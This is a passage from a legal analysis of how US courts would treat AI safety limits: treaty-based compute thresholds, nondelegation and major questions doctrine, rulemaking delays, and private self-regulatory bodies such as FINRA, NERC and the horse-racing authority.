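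The group lost because, according to Judge Randolph (2006) in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the countries had made an "agreement to agree," and their later decisions were political commitments that American courts could not enforce. He imagined a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, and a later meeting where officials set a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. Nobody, he argued, would think the meeting had changed US law. If the decisions were law, he added, Congress would have either handed lawmaking to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent. He read the statute in a way that avoided deciding whether the Constitution allows either.

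The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty that would test this precedent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 figure in many US proposals, and require approval for runs above 10^22. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would appoint the head of a technical body. If delay posed a security risk, that person could change the limits immediately for 30 days. The change would then lapse unless the Council approved it, and either country could veto it. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the technical body still updates the thresholds and the Council still holds the authority.

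If the technical body cut the limit to 10^23, the United States might have a duty to China to stop a training run in Texas. But under Randolph's reasoning, a US court could not enforce the new limit against the developer based on the change alone. Congress would have to make the limit enforceable, and the ozone laws are a possible model.

For methyl bromide, Congress told EPA to follow the treaty's phaseout schedule as it stood on October 21, 1998. Copying a treaty as of a fixed date is constitutionally safe but useless for a limit that has to change overnight. Congress also defined the Protocol to include certain later "adjustments" by its members. A similar clause could automatically make each new AI limit US law, but it would invite the constitutional challenge that Randolph avoided. Letting the commerce secretary adopt the new limit by emergency order would be safer. The developer could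 then sue the secretary, and an American official would be responsible for the decision. But the secretary could also refuse, and leave the United States in breach of the treaty.

### Five AI cases

If a federal testing body concludes that a new model can carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, the developer's legal position depends on the consequences Congress has attached to that finding.

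| Effect of the finding | Whom it binds | Who can sue | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body publishes it | Nobody | Nobody, over the finding alone | If an agency later uses it in a binding decision |
| The commerce secretary must consider it | The secretary, who must consider it but may disagree | Anyone the secretary's decision injures | After the secretary decides |
| The secretary must answer it with reasons | The secretary, who must respond but may disagree | Anyone the secretary's decision injures | After the secretary decides |
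| It bars release unless the secretary blocks it | The developer, once the time for blocking it runs out | The developer | Probably when the ban takes effect |
| It bars release at once | The developer | The developer | Immediately |

A published result can hurt a company badly and still have no legal consequences. In 2022 EPA advised that drinking water with up to 10 nanograms per liter of the chemical HFPO-DA was safe over a lifetime. The chemical company Chemours sued, and the Third Circuit (2024) dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. If an AI developer lost customers over a bad test score and sued, a court would probably dismiss its case too, unless another statute attached a penalty to the score.

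A duty to consider the finding gives the developer only a narrow claim. Scalia wrote in *Bennett* that an official with discretion over the outcome may not skip the required procedure. If the secretary banned the model without reading a report that favored it, a court could set the ban aside, but the secretary could then read the report and ban the model again.

A duty to answer with reasons is more useful, because a judge can compare the reasons with the evidence. The finding still probably isn't final, since the secretary can reject it without exposing anyone to a penalty. If Congress made rejection very hard, for example by requiring strong contrary evidence, the finding would start to resemble the biological opinion in *Bennett*.

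When a body's finding takes effect unless the secretary blocks it, the body's members are federal officers, as the health panel's were in *Braidwood*. A court would probably tell a developer that sued on the day of the finding to wait, because the secretary might still block the ban. If the secretary then let the ban take effect without comment, the court would have only the body's reasons to examine.

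A ban that applies at once lets the developer go to court without first releasing the model and risking prosecution. The Fable 5 letter was such a ban. It would probably have passed both *Bennett* conditions, but Congress has exempted most export control decisions from APA review. That left Anthropic with narrower claims, for example that Lutnick had exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution. A similar exemption in the AI statute would block APA review even of a final decision.

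People who want stricter limits will find it harder to sue than developers will. Anyone who goes to federal court must show a concrete injury that the decision caused and that a court could remedy. A developer can point to lost sales, but a member of the public would have to show that the secretary's leniency had increased their own risk. The environmental group in the ozone case managed this because experts on both sides had estimated that EPA's rule gave each person a 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 129,000 lifetime chance of nonfatal skin cancer, which implied two to four cases among the group's nearly half a million members. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for a catastrophe caused by AI. Congress could let "any person" sue, as it did in the Endangered Species Act, but it cannot waive the constitutional requirement of an injury.

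## How much of the decision Congress may hand over

A developer challenging a binding AI limit can argue that the agency had no power to set it. Agencies get their powers from statutes, so the developer can claim either that the Constitution barred Congress from handing over so much of the decision, or that Congress never did hand it over. Agencies almost always win on the constitutional point. They are more likely to lose on what the statute means, especially if it is old and doesn't mention AI.

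### The intelligible-principle test

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not give that power away. It may still let an agency work out how to apply a law. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required the statute to contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, which means it must make clear what policy the agency must pursue and where its authority ends. The Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

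Congress must give an agency more guidance when it delegates more power. It can let an agency define "country" grain elevators with almost no guidance, but it must provide more when the agency's decision will affect the whole economy. A power to decide which frontier models may exist is much closer to the economy-wide case.

The leading recent decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, from June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecommunications carriers to subsidize service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and hospitals. Every quarter it sets the percentage of revenue that carriers must pay, which was 25.2% at the start of 2022. The nonprofit Consumers' Research argued that the right figure was zero, because Congress had set no rate or cap and had therefore given away its power to tax.

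Justice Kagan, writing for a 6–3 majority, upheld the scheme. The statute requires the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" to support the subsidy programs. She read that word as both a floor and a ceiling, so the FCC breaks the law if it raises much less or much more than the programs cost. According to SCOTUSblog, she accepted that the word alone did not decide the case. A ceiling tied to the cost of the programs restricts very little unless the statute also restricts the programs, and she found that it did.

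An AI agency could draw on Justice Kagan's discussion of changing technology in FCC v. Consumers' Research. The statute in that case describes universal service as "an evolving level" of service, which the FCC redefines periodically as technology advances. The statute limits the FCC's discretion by requiring it to consider the same criteria each time, such as whether a service is essential to education, health or safety, and whether most households already buy it. Congress can apparently let an agency keep revising a threshold if the statute sets the criteria for revising it.

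Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He thought Congress had to set a rate or a cap for any domestic tax. He wrote that "universal service" had no established meaning, so the FCC could decide how much to collect. He also wrote that Congress might give an agency wide leeway to design a tax stamp but would need to give "far more detailed instructions" for regulating an entire industry. In a 2019 dissent, he had argued that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. On that view, an AI statute would have to specify which dangers justify a ban.

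After 2019, five justices seemed ready to replace the test, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *What FCC v. Consumers’ Research Means for the Future of the Nondelegation*, but only three dissented in *Consumers’ Research* in 2025. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined Justice Kagan's majority opinion, still worried about delegations to independent agencies. He suggested that the Court could either let presidents fire the agencies' leaders or apply a stricter test to what Congress delegates to them. The Court has since let presidents fire them, in *Slaughter*, so an AI commission would probably not face Kavanaugh's stricter test.

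### Who decides what the statute means

Under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still draw on the agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept to it since. This gives an agency little help in defending an AI threshold, because the threshold is supposed to change.

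*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* illustrates the difference with a dispute about motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors." In 2010 the department included motors of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers objected that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. A court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today the judges would probably choose the better reading themselves. They would have even less guidance in interpreting "frontier model," because the phrase has no settled ordinary meaning.

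Congress can avoid this problem by expressly letting the agency define the term. The Court's examples in *Loper Bright* include a statute that requires companies to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate." If an AI statute used similar wording, a court would check only that the agency had stayed within its delegated authority and reasoned properly.

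Under the APA, judges also still defer to agencies on questions of fact and policy. That deference would apply to a finding that a model can break into a power company's network, but not to the legal question of whether the statute covers a model that can do so only with a human's help. Kagan warned in her *Loper Bright* dissent that courts would now play a commanding role in deciding what rules constrain AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI paper, she somewhat overstated this, since Congress can still delegate definitions explicitly. But her concern holds for situations Congress didn't foresee, because it can only delegate the definition of terms it thought to include, and a new kind of AI system may raise questions about other words in the statute.

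### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance needs clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the statute. Courts are especially suspicious when an agency claims a sweeping new power under an old law.

The Supreme Court first used the major questions doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act let the EPA set standards for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction." In 2015 the EPA decided that such a system could include moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court held that Congress had not clearly given the agency power to restructure the energy market. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that Congress had chosen broad words because it knew that a rigid law would soon be obsolete. The majority rejected that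 argument, which applies at least as well to AI.

In two other cases, the Court refused to read a law about "safe and healthful working conditions" as authorizing a vaccine mandate for 84 million people, or a power to "waive or modify" loan rules as authorizing the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. An AI licensing system would probably face the same scrutiny. Mark and Scher (*Governing AI R&D*, 2025) have "no doubt" that it would, and note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone. Scher also helped write MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence.

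### What the tariff ruling adds

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. President Trump used it to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the act does not authorize tariffs.

The majority did not agree on the major questions doctrine. Only Gorsuch and Justice Barrett joined the part of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion that relied on it, so that part is not binding. Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, because a tariff is a tax and the government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. Even the doctrine's supporters disagree about what it is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against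 Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). Gorsuch treats it as a special rule that protects Congress's power, while Barrett considers it part of reading any text in context.

Law professor Ronald Levin concludes in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the doctrine may matter less than it once seemed to. He points out that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests Roberts would have decided the case differently without it.

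That may be right about how judges explain their decisions, but it should not reassure an AI agency much. The three dissenters did not reject the doctrine. Kavanaugh, writing for them, argued that IEEPA clearly allowed tariffs and that the doctrine should not extend to foreign affairs statutes. In *Consumers' Research* he had endorsed the doctrine for domestic rules. If Thomas and Alito agree with him on that, six justices would apply some version of it to a limit on releasing models within the United States. The other three justices have now shown that they can reject a sweeping claim of power without it.

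Roberts also rejected an exception for emergencies. The government had argued that Congress writes emergency laws broadly so that presidents can respond to the unforeseen. He replied, quoting an earlier justice, that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies," and noted that dozens of emergencies declared under the act are still in effect, one of them after more than four decades. He rejected a foreign-affairs exception for tariffs because the Constitution gives the power to impose them in peacetime to Congress alone, but he left open the possibility of an exception for powers that the president partly shares.

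### AI limits based on older statutes

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the best-known attempt to base an AI threshold on an old statute. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing supplies that the military needs. Besides its 10^26 reporting threshold, the order set a lower one of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both figures applied only until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, which it was supposed to update regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Nobody had challenged it in court, so no judge decided whether the act authorized it.

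Mark and Scher think it would be too risky to rely on the act again. It lets the president put defense orders ahead of private contracts, stop people from hoarding scarce materials, and collect information. On a generous reading, the power to collect information might support a duty to report large training runs. None of the three powers clearly lets the president stop a training run or block a release. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are hard to describe as a scarce material because anyone who has them can copy them. The act might therefore support a coverage threshold that triggers reporting, but it is a poor basis for a safety limit.

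Export control laws provide a stronger legal basis for a limit aimed at foreigners. IEEPA expressly lets the president "prohibit" exports, so a ban on selling a dangerous model to a foreign buyer would avoid the problem that defeated the tariffs. But the transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and the threat must come largely from outside the United States. A training run in Texas for American customers fits those conditions poorly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for Commerce Department export licenses, is similarly limited because it deals mainly with exports. The Fable 5 order showed that it is unclear whether even a foreigner's use of a model over the internet counts as an export.

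A president who used these laws to license frontier models at home would be finding a transformative power in an old statute, which the Court has repeatedly distrusted. A narrower order to protect military secrets from a named adversary would have a better chance of being upheld. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, both Kavanaugh and Gorsuch see fewer problems with broad delegations in foreign affairs, where the president has constitutional powers of his own.

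An existing agency cannot easily set binding limits. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, may write voluntary standards for industry, but Mark and Scher point out that its founding statute gives it no power to enforce them. They conclude that broad limits on model capabilities will need a new act of Congress.

### Three ways to write the new law

Suppose Congress is choosing between three clauses:

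- The broad duty: "The agency shall prevent unreasonable AI risk."
- The list of harms: "The agency shall by regulation limit the training and release of frontier models, as it defines them, to prevent mass-casualty weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control. It shall consider the likelihood and severity of each harm, the available safeguards, and the cost of the limit to the public."
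- The adjustable number: "No one may train a model using more than 10^26 operations without a license. The agency may change this figure to any number from 10^25 to 10^27."

| Clause | Intelligible principle | *Loper Bright* | Major questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad duty | Probably passes, perhaps over three dissents | Courts decide what counts as an "AI risk" | Probably fails as a basis for licenses or bans |
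| List of harms | Passes | The agency defines "frontier model"; courts decide whether a new danger is on the list | Probably passes, because it names the power |
| Adjustable number | Probably passes, even for justices who want caps | Courts decide which operations count as training | Passes for the number, but gives no power to change the unit |

The broad duty has some chance of surviving in court. The Court has upheld statutes that were about as vague, including one that only asked for results that were "generally fair and equitable" and served the law's purposes. *Loper Bright* also lists "reasonable" among the words that leave an agency flexibility. But the clause doesn't mention licenses or bans. The Court found no authority for a vaccine mandate in "safe and healthful working conditions," so it is unlikely to find authority for a ban on training in "unreasonable AI risk." The agency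 might be able to use the clause for something modest, such as requiring developers to keep records, and still lose if it tried to stop a model.

Like the universal-service law, the list of harms comes with a stated purpose and criteria that the agency must always consider. It also explicitly includes the power to limit training and release. But the agency is limited to the list. If it wanted to restrict models that manipulate voters, a court would probably hold that Congress had left that danger out. Developers could also sue over how the agency handled each factor, because courts strike down rules when an agency ignores an important part of the problem or relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.

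Congress often delegates tariffs much as the example delegates its adjustable number. In *Learning Resources*, Roberts pointed to statutes that cap a tariff at 15% for 150 days, or at 50%, and that require investigations first. But a numerical limit can be too loose to constrain an agency. According to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Delays Delegation’s Reckoning for Another Day*, Kagan gave the example of a $5 trillion cap on what an agency may collect. A range from 10^20 to 10^30 operations would be just as loose. Even the narrower range in the example gives the agency no reason to choose one figure over another, so the clause also needs to state a purpose.

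The clause also gives the agency no power over a dangerous model trained with only 10^24 operations. Congress might try to avoid this by letting the agency update the "technical conditions" that define a frontier model, as Biden's order did. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical agency that uses a compute threshold under such a law for ten years and then adds a capability threshold to cover a new, efficient kind of system. A skeptical court might hold that the law's general wording did not clearly authorize a new and larger licensing system.

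The safest statute would therefore combine the list and the number. Congress would forbid unlicensed training above 10^26 operations and name the harms it wants to prevent. The statute would expressly let the agency change the figure within a range, decide how to count operations, and switch to a capability threshold if the agency finds that computation no longer predicts those harms. Courts would still review that finding, but a developer could hardly argue that Congress never considered the switch.

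### Advice on definitions and licensing

The Institute for Law & AI paper recommends that Congress put a general definition in the statute and let the agency update a more detailed one. It warns that a narrow power to revise compute figures may be useless after a technical breakthrough. It also warns that a very broad power leaves unelected officials to decide whom to regulate and invites a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

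The company-spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in their Carnegie Endowment paper would need less updating. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They expect spending at the leading companies to change more slowly than the models do, and think generalist legislators could follow it more easily. The test is a good way to set a coverage threshold, but it does not determine what a covered company may release, so a law with safety limits would still need to delegate the setting of those limits.

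Their sample wording is only an illustration, but it would also give courts plenty to interpret. It counts spending on models meant to show reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition." A company near the threshold could dispute those words for years. Letting the agency define them would help, but it would bring back some of the delegation the spending test was supposed to avoid.

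Mark and Scher, who concentrate on licensing, argue that the statute need not list every policy, such as restrictions on publishing weights, as long as those policies clearly fall within the agency's authority. That may be enough for Justice Barrett, who looks for the most natural reading of a statute. Justice Gorsuch wants a clear statement, so Congress would be wise to name the most controversial powers. Doing so would add only a few lines to the statute, but it might lose the bill votes.

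### How long a new limit takes

An agency with clear authority may still be too slow. The usual steps for a significant rule are:

1. The White House's regulatory office reviews the draft, for up to 90 days.
2. The agency publishes the draft and takes comments, usually for 30 to 60 days and sometimes for 180.
3. The agency answers the comments and revises the rule.
4. The White House reviews the final version, for up to another 90 days.
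5. The agency publishes the rule, which takes effect at least 30 days later.

With a 60-day comment period and full reviews, the rulemaking takes 270 days, not counting the time the agency spends drafting the rule and answering comments. If the agency wants to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies, it needs separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The steps Mark and Scher list for that approval add up to 268 days, although they give the total as 208. Some of these steps can run alongside the rulemaking. A change in the compute figure might not require new forms, but a switch to capability tests probably would.

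An agency can skip public comment for "good cause," when comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It must state its reasons in the rule, and courts read the exception narrowly. In 2004 a federal appeals court accepted its use for a rule that let the government revoke pilots' certificates on security grounds, even though the agencies had issued the rule more than a year after the September 11 attacks. A district court later blocked the federal mask mandate for travelers, partly because it thought the government had used the exception improperly. Agencies still use the exception often. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 government audit which found that agencies had issued about a third of rules without prior notice.

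The good cause exception suits a sudden discovery, such as finding that a released model helps people make a pathogen, much better than it suits routine updates. AI models are known to improve every few months, so a judge may ask why the agency did not start earlier. The APA also exempts military and foreign affairs functions from public comment. That exemption could cover a limit on foreign access but would be hard to apply to a general rule about domestic releases.

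Congress can solve most of this in the statute. It can exempt threshold updates from White House review and the paperwork law, or set deadlines too short for the usual process. It could also let the agency impose a temporary limit immediately and take comments while it is in force. Acting quickly would still be legally risky, because courts also set aside rules that are "arbitrary and capricious," and an agency that acts in two weeks will have less evidence to show a judge.

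An AI agency could also save time by copying how the FCC sets its quarterly charge. An FCC regulation fixes the formula as the programs' projected costs divided by the carriers' projected revenue. Each quarter the FCC publishes the new percentage, which takes effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The AI agency could take comments once on a method, such as setting the compute threshold at the smallest training run that has produced a stated score on a hacking test. It could then publish a new figure every quarter. This would work only if the method left little to judgment, since a contested choice about which tests to count would look like a new rule.

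Courts could still review the figures even if they were updated often. The 25.2% charge had expired long before the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on it, but the Court heard the case anyway because each charge lasts only three months and the same carriers would face another one.

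## When a private body may write or enforce the rules

A private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, helps the FCC work out its quarterly charge by forecasting what the subsidy programs will cost and compiling the carriers' revenue projections. Consumers' Research argued that this arrangement was also unconstitutional. It relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, which lets private parties help with regulation only if a public body oversees them and makes the final decision. An industry body that helped to set limits on AI would have to pass the same test.

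### Two coal cases

Congress once based minimum wages and maximum hours for coal miners on agreements between the miners and the largest producers. These terms bound smaller producers even if they had not agreed to them. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because businesses were making rules for their own competitors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026).

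Congress then amended the law so that regional boards of producers would propose minimum coal prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). The producers were as self-interested as those in *Carter Coal*, since they were proposing prices for their own product, but their proposals became binding only when the commission adopted them.

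*Carter Coal* combined two objections that courts now often separate. The first is that giving rivals power over a business is unfair and so violates due process. The second is that government power belongs to the government, however fair-minded the private person using it may be. A charity with no stake in the industry would avoid the first objection but could still lose on the second.

### The private company in Consumers' Research

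Justice Kagan's majority applied *Sunshine Anthracite* to the telecom company and found it "broadly subordinate" to the FCC. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget. The company must follow the FCC's rules, and anyone it harms can ask the FCC to review the matter afresh. Above all, its projections have no legal effect until the FCC uses them to set the charge.

The challengers replied that the FCC rubber-stamps the company's figures. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court thought it sufficient that private recommendations "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given." Judges will therefore not usually ask how carefully an agency considered a recommendation before approving it. This favors private experts, because an overworked agency may adopt their advice nearly every time.

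The Court described the company in that case as making no policy and "just doing arithmetic," which is an unusually limited role. A group that proposed how dangerous an AI model may be would have to exercise judgment. But the coal boards' proposals also involved plenty of judgment, and the Court relied on *Sunshine Anthracite* without casting doubt on it. A private body can probably propose policy as long as an agency has real power to reject its proposals.

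### How three private regulators work

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency, in this case the SEC. Firms that trade securities for the public generally have to join. FINRA drafts a rule and files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and must approve it if it is consistent with the securities laws. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them.

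When FINRA's staff think a broker has broken a rule, they bring a complaint before a FINRA hearing panel. The broker can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. An appeal to the SEC normally suspends a fine, but it does not automatically suspend an order expelling a firm or barring a person from the industry.

Member firms elect some of FINRA's governors and the board picks others. The SEC does not choose the board, but it has other ways to control FINRA, as Judge Duncan (2026) explained in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*. It can remove board members for cause, enforce the rules itself, take away FINRA's power to enforce them, or end FINRA's regulatory role.

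The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for keeping the power grid running. Congress authorized mandatory standards in 2005, two years after a blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Utilities and other interested parties vote on a draft, NERC's board adopts it, and NERC files it with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC may approve a standard only if it finds the standard reasonable and in the public interest. It can send a standard back or order NERC to address a particular problem, but it cannot write the replacement.

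NERC and its regional partners investigate violations and can fine a utility after a hearing. They must then send FERC notice of the fine and the record of the case, and the fine cannot take effect until the 31st day after that. FERC can review the fine without waiting for an appeal. If the utility appeals, the fine still takes effect on schedule unless FERC suspends it. FERC can also pursue violators directly.

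The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is the newest of the three. Congress passed the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act in 2020 to replace differing state rules on doping and racetrack safety. The authority's own nominating committee selects its nine board members, five from outside the industry and four from inside it. The authority writes the rules, and the FTC publishes them for comment and has 60 days to approve or reject them.

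A separate private organization, the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit, enforces the doping rules on the authority's behalf. It tests horses without notice, and a trainer can be liable for a banned substance without knowing about it. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a trainer who contests a charge goes first to arbitration, then to an administrative law judge at the FTC, perhaps to the commissioners, and finally to a federal court. The arbitration decision counts as the authority's own, and the penalty takes effect at that point unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

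| | FINRA | NERC | Horse-racing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board | Member firms and the board itself | A committee representing NERC's members | The authority's nominating committee |
| What the agency can do to a rule | Approve, reject or rewrite it | Approve it, send it back, or order a new draft | Approve, reject or rewrite it |
| When a penalty takes effect | Usually after any SEC review, except for expulsions and bars | At least 31 days after notice to FERC | As soon as the authority makes its decision, unless a judge or the FTC suspends it |
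| Whether the agency can enforce the rules itself | Yes | Yes | No, according to the Fifth Circuit |

None of the three agencies appoints the private board it supervises. The FCC, by contrast, appoints the telecom company's board, and Texas argued that the horse-racing authority should lose because the FTC can't appoint its board. Duncan answered that, for rulemaking, the FTC's control over the content of the rules matters much more than who appoints the board.

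### How Congress saved the horse-racing rules

The horse-racing authority first lost in court over its rulemaking. Under the 2020 act, the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule was bad policy. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the authority's view. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this made the agency subordinate to the private body.

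Congress responded within weeks by copying a provision from the securities laws to let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits agree that this fixed the problem, although the authority still drafts the rules first and a rule can stay in force while the FTC works on replacing it.

NERC's arrangement falls between the two versions of the horse-racing law. Like the FTC before the amendment, FERC cannot rewrite a rule it dislikes. But FERC can reject a standard as bad policy, which the FTC could not do. A court that follows *Sunshine Anthracite* would probably accept NERC's arrangement, although the commission in that case could also modify the proposals.

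### The split over enforcement

On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down the authority's enforcement powers. Duncan's opinion treats investigating, searching, fining and suing as executive acts in their own right. The authority could do all of these without asking the FTC. The FTC could cancel a penalty later, but by then investigators might have searched a barn, taken records and put a trainer out of work.

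One of his examples is a veterinarian who left two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer for two weeks after the ban took effect. The authority's investigators searched the trailer and found them. The authority accepted that the vet had bought the substance long before it was illegal and had forgotten about it, but still fined the vet $5,000 and suspended them for 14 months. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to hear the case. Other people settle, so the FTC never rules on their cases. By June 2026, the authority had listed 3,307 enforcement rulings.

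The authority can also ask a federal court for an order against a racetrack or a trainer, and the statute gives the FTC no part in that decision. This is the strongest point in the opinion, because *Buckley* treated suing to enforce federal law as a job for executive officers. The SEC, by contrast, brings its own lawsuits rather than depending on FINRA. Duncan expressly left open whether FINRA's arrangement is constitutional.

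The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, had upheld the same provisions on December 17, 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote for a unanimous panel that the authority "yields to FTC supervision and lacks the final say," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). He relied on the FTC's power to reconsider any penalty from scratch. He also thought the FTC could use its new rulemaking power to restrict searches, give accused people more rights, or require the authority to get permission before taking enforcement action.

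The type of lawsuit also mattered. The challengers in both courts attacked the enforcement provisions as written, without waiting for a particular penalty, so they had to show that the provisions could never operate lawfully. Sutton thought they would operate lawfully in an ordinary disciplinary case with full FTC review. The Sixth Circuit left harder cases until a court could see what the authority and the FTC had done.

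The two courts also disagree about what the FTC may do by rule. Duncan held that Congress had divided the work among the FTC, the authority and the enforcement unit, and that the FTC could not change this division by giving itself a veto. The FTC had already tried to do so in December 2025, when it approved a rule requiring its permission before the authority issues a subpoena or files an enforcement suit. If Duncan is right, that rule is probably invalid, and the authority is unconstitutional partly because the FTC lacks the power to supervise it properly.

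In August 2026 the Justice Department defended the law in the *Brief for the Federal Respondents* by Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026). The brief points out that the act lets the FTC approve and change rules about investigations, subpoenas and disciplinary hearings. It adds that if the text is unclear, courts should choose the reading that keeps the law constitutional. This is a good answer on subpoenas, which the act lists among the subjects for rules, but a weaker one on lawsuits, because the act gives the authority the power to sue without mentioning the FTC. The authority says it has never used its subpoena power or its power to sue.

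The government's main example is less convincing. If the authority decides from a race video that a jockey used the whip too often, the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself, so the government compares the authority's decision to a recommendation. But the authority's decision can keep the jockey from riding while the FTC reviews it, which a recommendation usually would not do. The comparison would be much stronger if penalties took effect only after the FTC had decided.

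### What the Supreme Court has done

The Supreme Court has intervened twice without deciding the enforcement question. In October 2024 it put an earlier version of the Fifth Circuit's ruling on hold, according to Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*. In June 2025 it vacated that ruling and the Sixth Circuit's first decision, and told both courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. Both courts then reached the same results again.

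On May 15, 2026, Oklahoma and the other challengers who lost in the Sixth Circuit asked the Supreme Court to hear their case (No. 25-1325). Sauer and colleagues want the Court to set that petition aside for now and take the Fifth Circuit case, in which both the government and the authority have filed petitions. They argue that this would let the Court review the only appeals court ruling against the enforcement provisions without reopening the rulemaking question.

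The petitions were still pending on September 8, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Cato Institute's undated post *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* reports that the justices were to meet that week to decide whether to take the Fifth Circuit case. The Fifth Circuit has suspended its ruling in the meantime. FBT Gibbons reported over the summer that the law remained in force in most of the country, but that other litigation kept it from applying in Louisiana and West Virginia.

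### Expulsion before government review

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* offers a middle position between the two circuits. FINRA had accused Alpine, a Utah brokerage, of charging customers unreasonable fees, and a FINRA panel ordered it to stop. FINRA then alleged that Alpine was disobeying the order and opened a fast-track case to expel it. A firm like Alpine has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion would have closed its business almost at once.

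In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC could review the decision. The SEC could have reversed the expulsion afterward, but a brokerage that has lost its customers and staff may not survive long enough to benefit. The court let FINRA continue its case but blocked any expulsion from taking effect until the SEC had reviewed it or Alpine had let the deadline for an appeal pass.

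The ruling was preliminary and covered only expulsion, so it does not show that FINRA's fines or investigations are unlawful. But it suggests asking, for other private regulators, whether the overseeing agency can still undo the harm by the time it reviews a decision. The agency can refund a trainer's fine, but it cannot give back a missed racing season. Similarly, a developer ordered to withdraw an AI model could permanently lose customers.

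### Why rules survive more easily

A private body may do almost all the work on a rule, but an agency must approve the text before anyone has to obey it. This gives the agency one point at which it can stop the rule, because an official who dislikes the text can refuse to sign.

Enforcement has no single point at which an agency can review every decision. Searches, subpoenas and suspensions affect people on the day they happen. An agency that sees only the final penalty misses most of the decisions, including every decision not to act. Nobody appeals a decision not to investigate, so a private enforcer that was lenient with its largest members might never have to justify that to the agency.

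Congress can reduce the risk by having the agency make decisions earlier in the process. It can require the private body to get the agency's approval for searches, subpoenas and lawsuits. FTC rules already require this for subpoenas and lawsuits. Congress can also delay penalties until the agency has reviewed them, and let the agency bring cases itself when the private body will not. The statute governing NERC already does some of this. Even under the Fifth Circuit's approach, a private group could probably test products and refer suspected violations to the agency, since another part of the horse-racing act lets the authority do little more than recommend action against deceptive horse sales.

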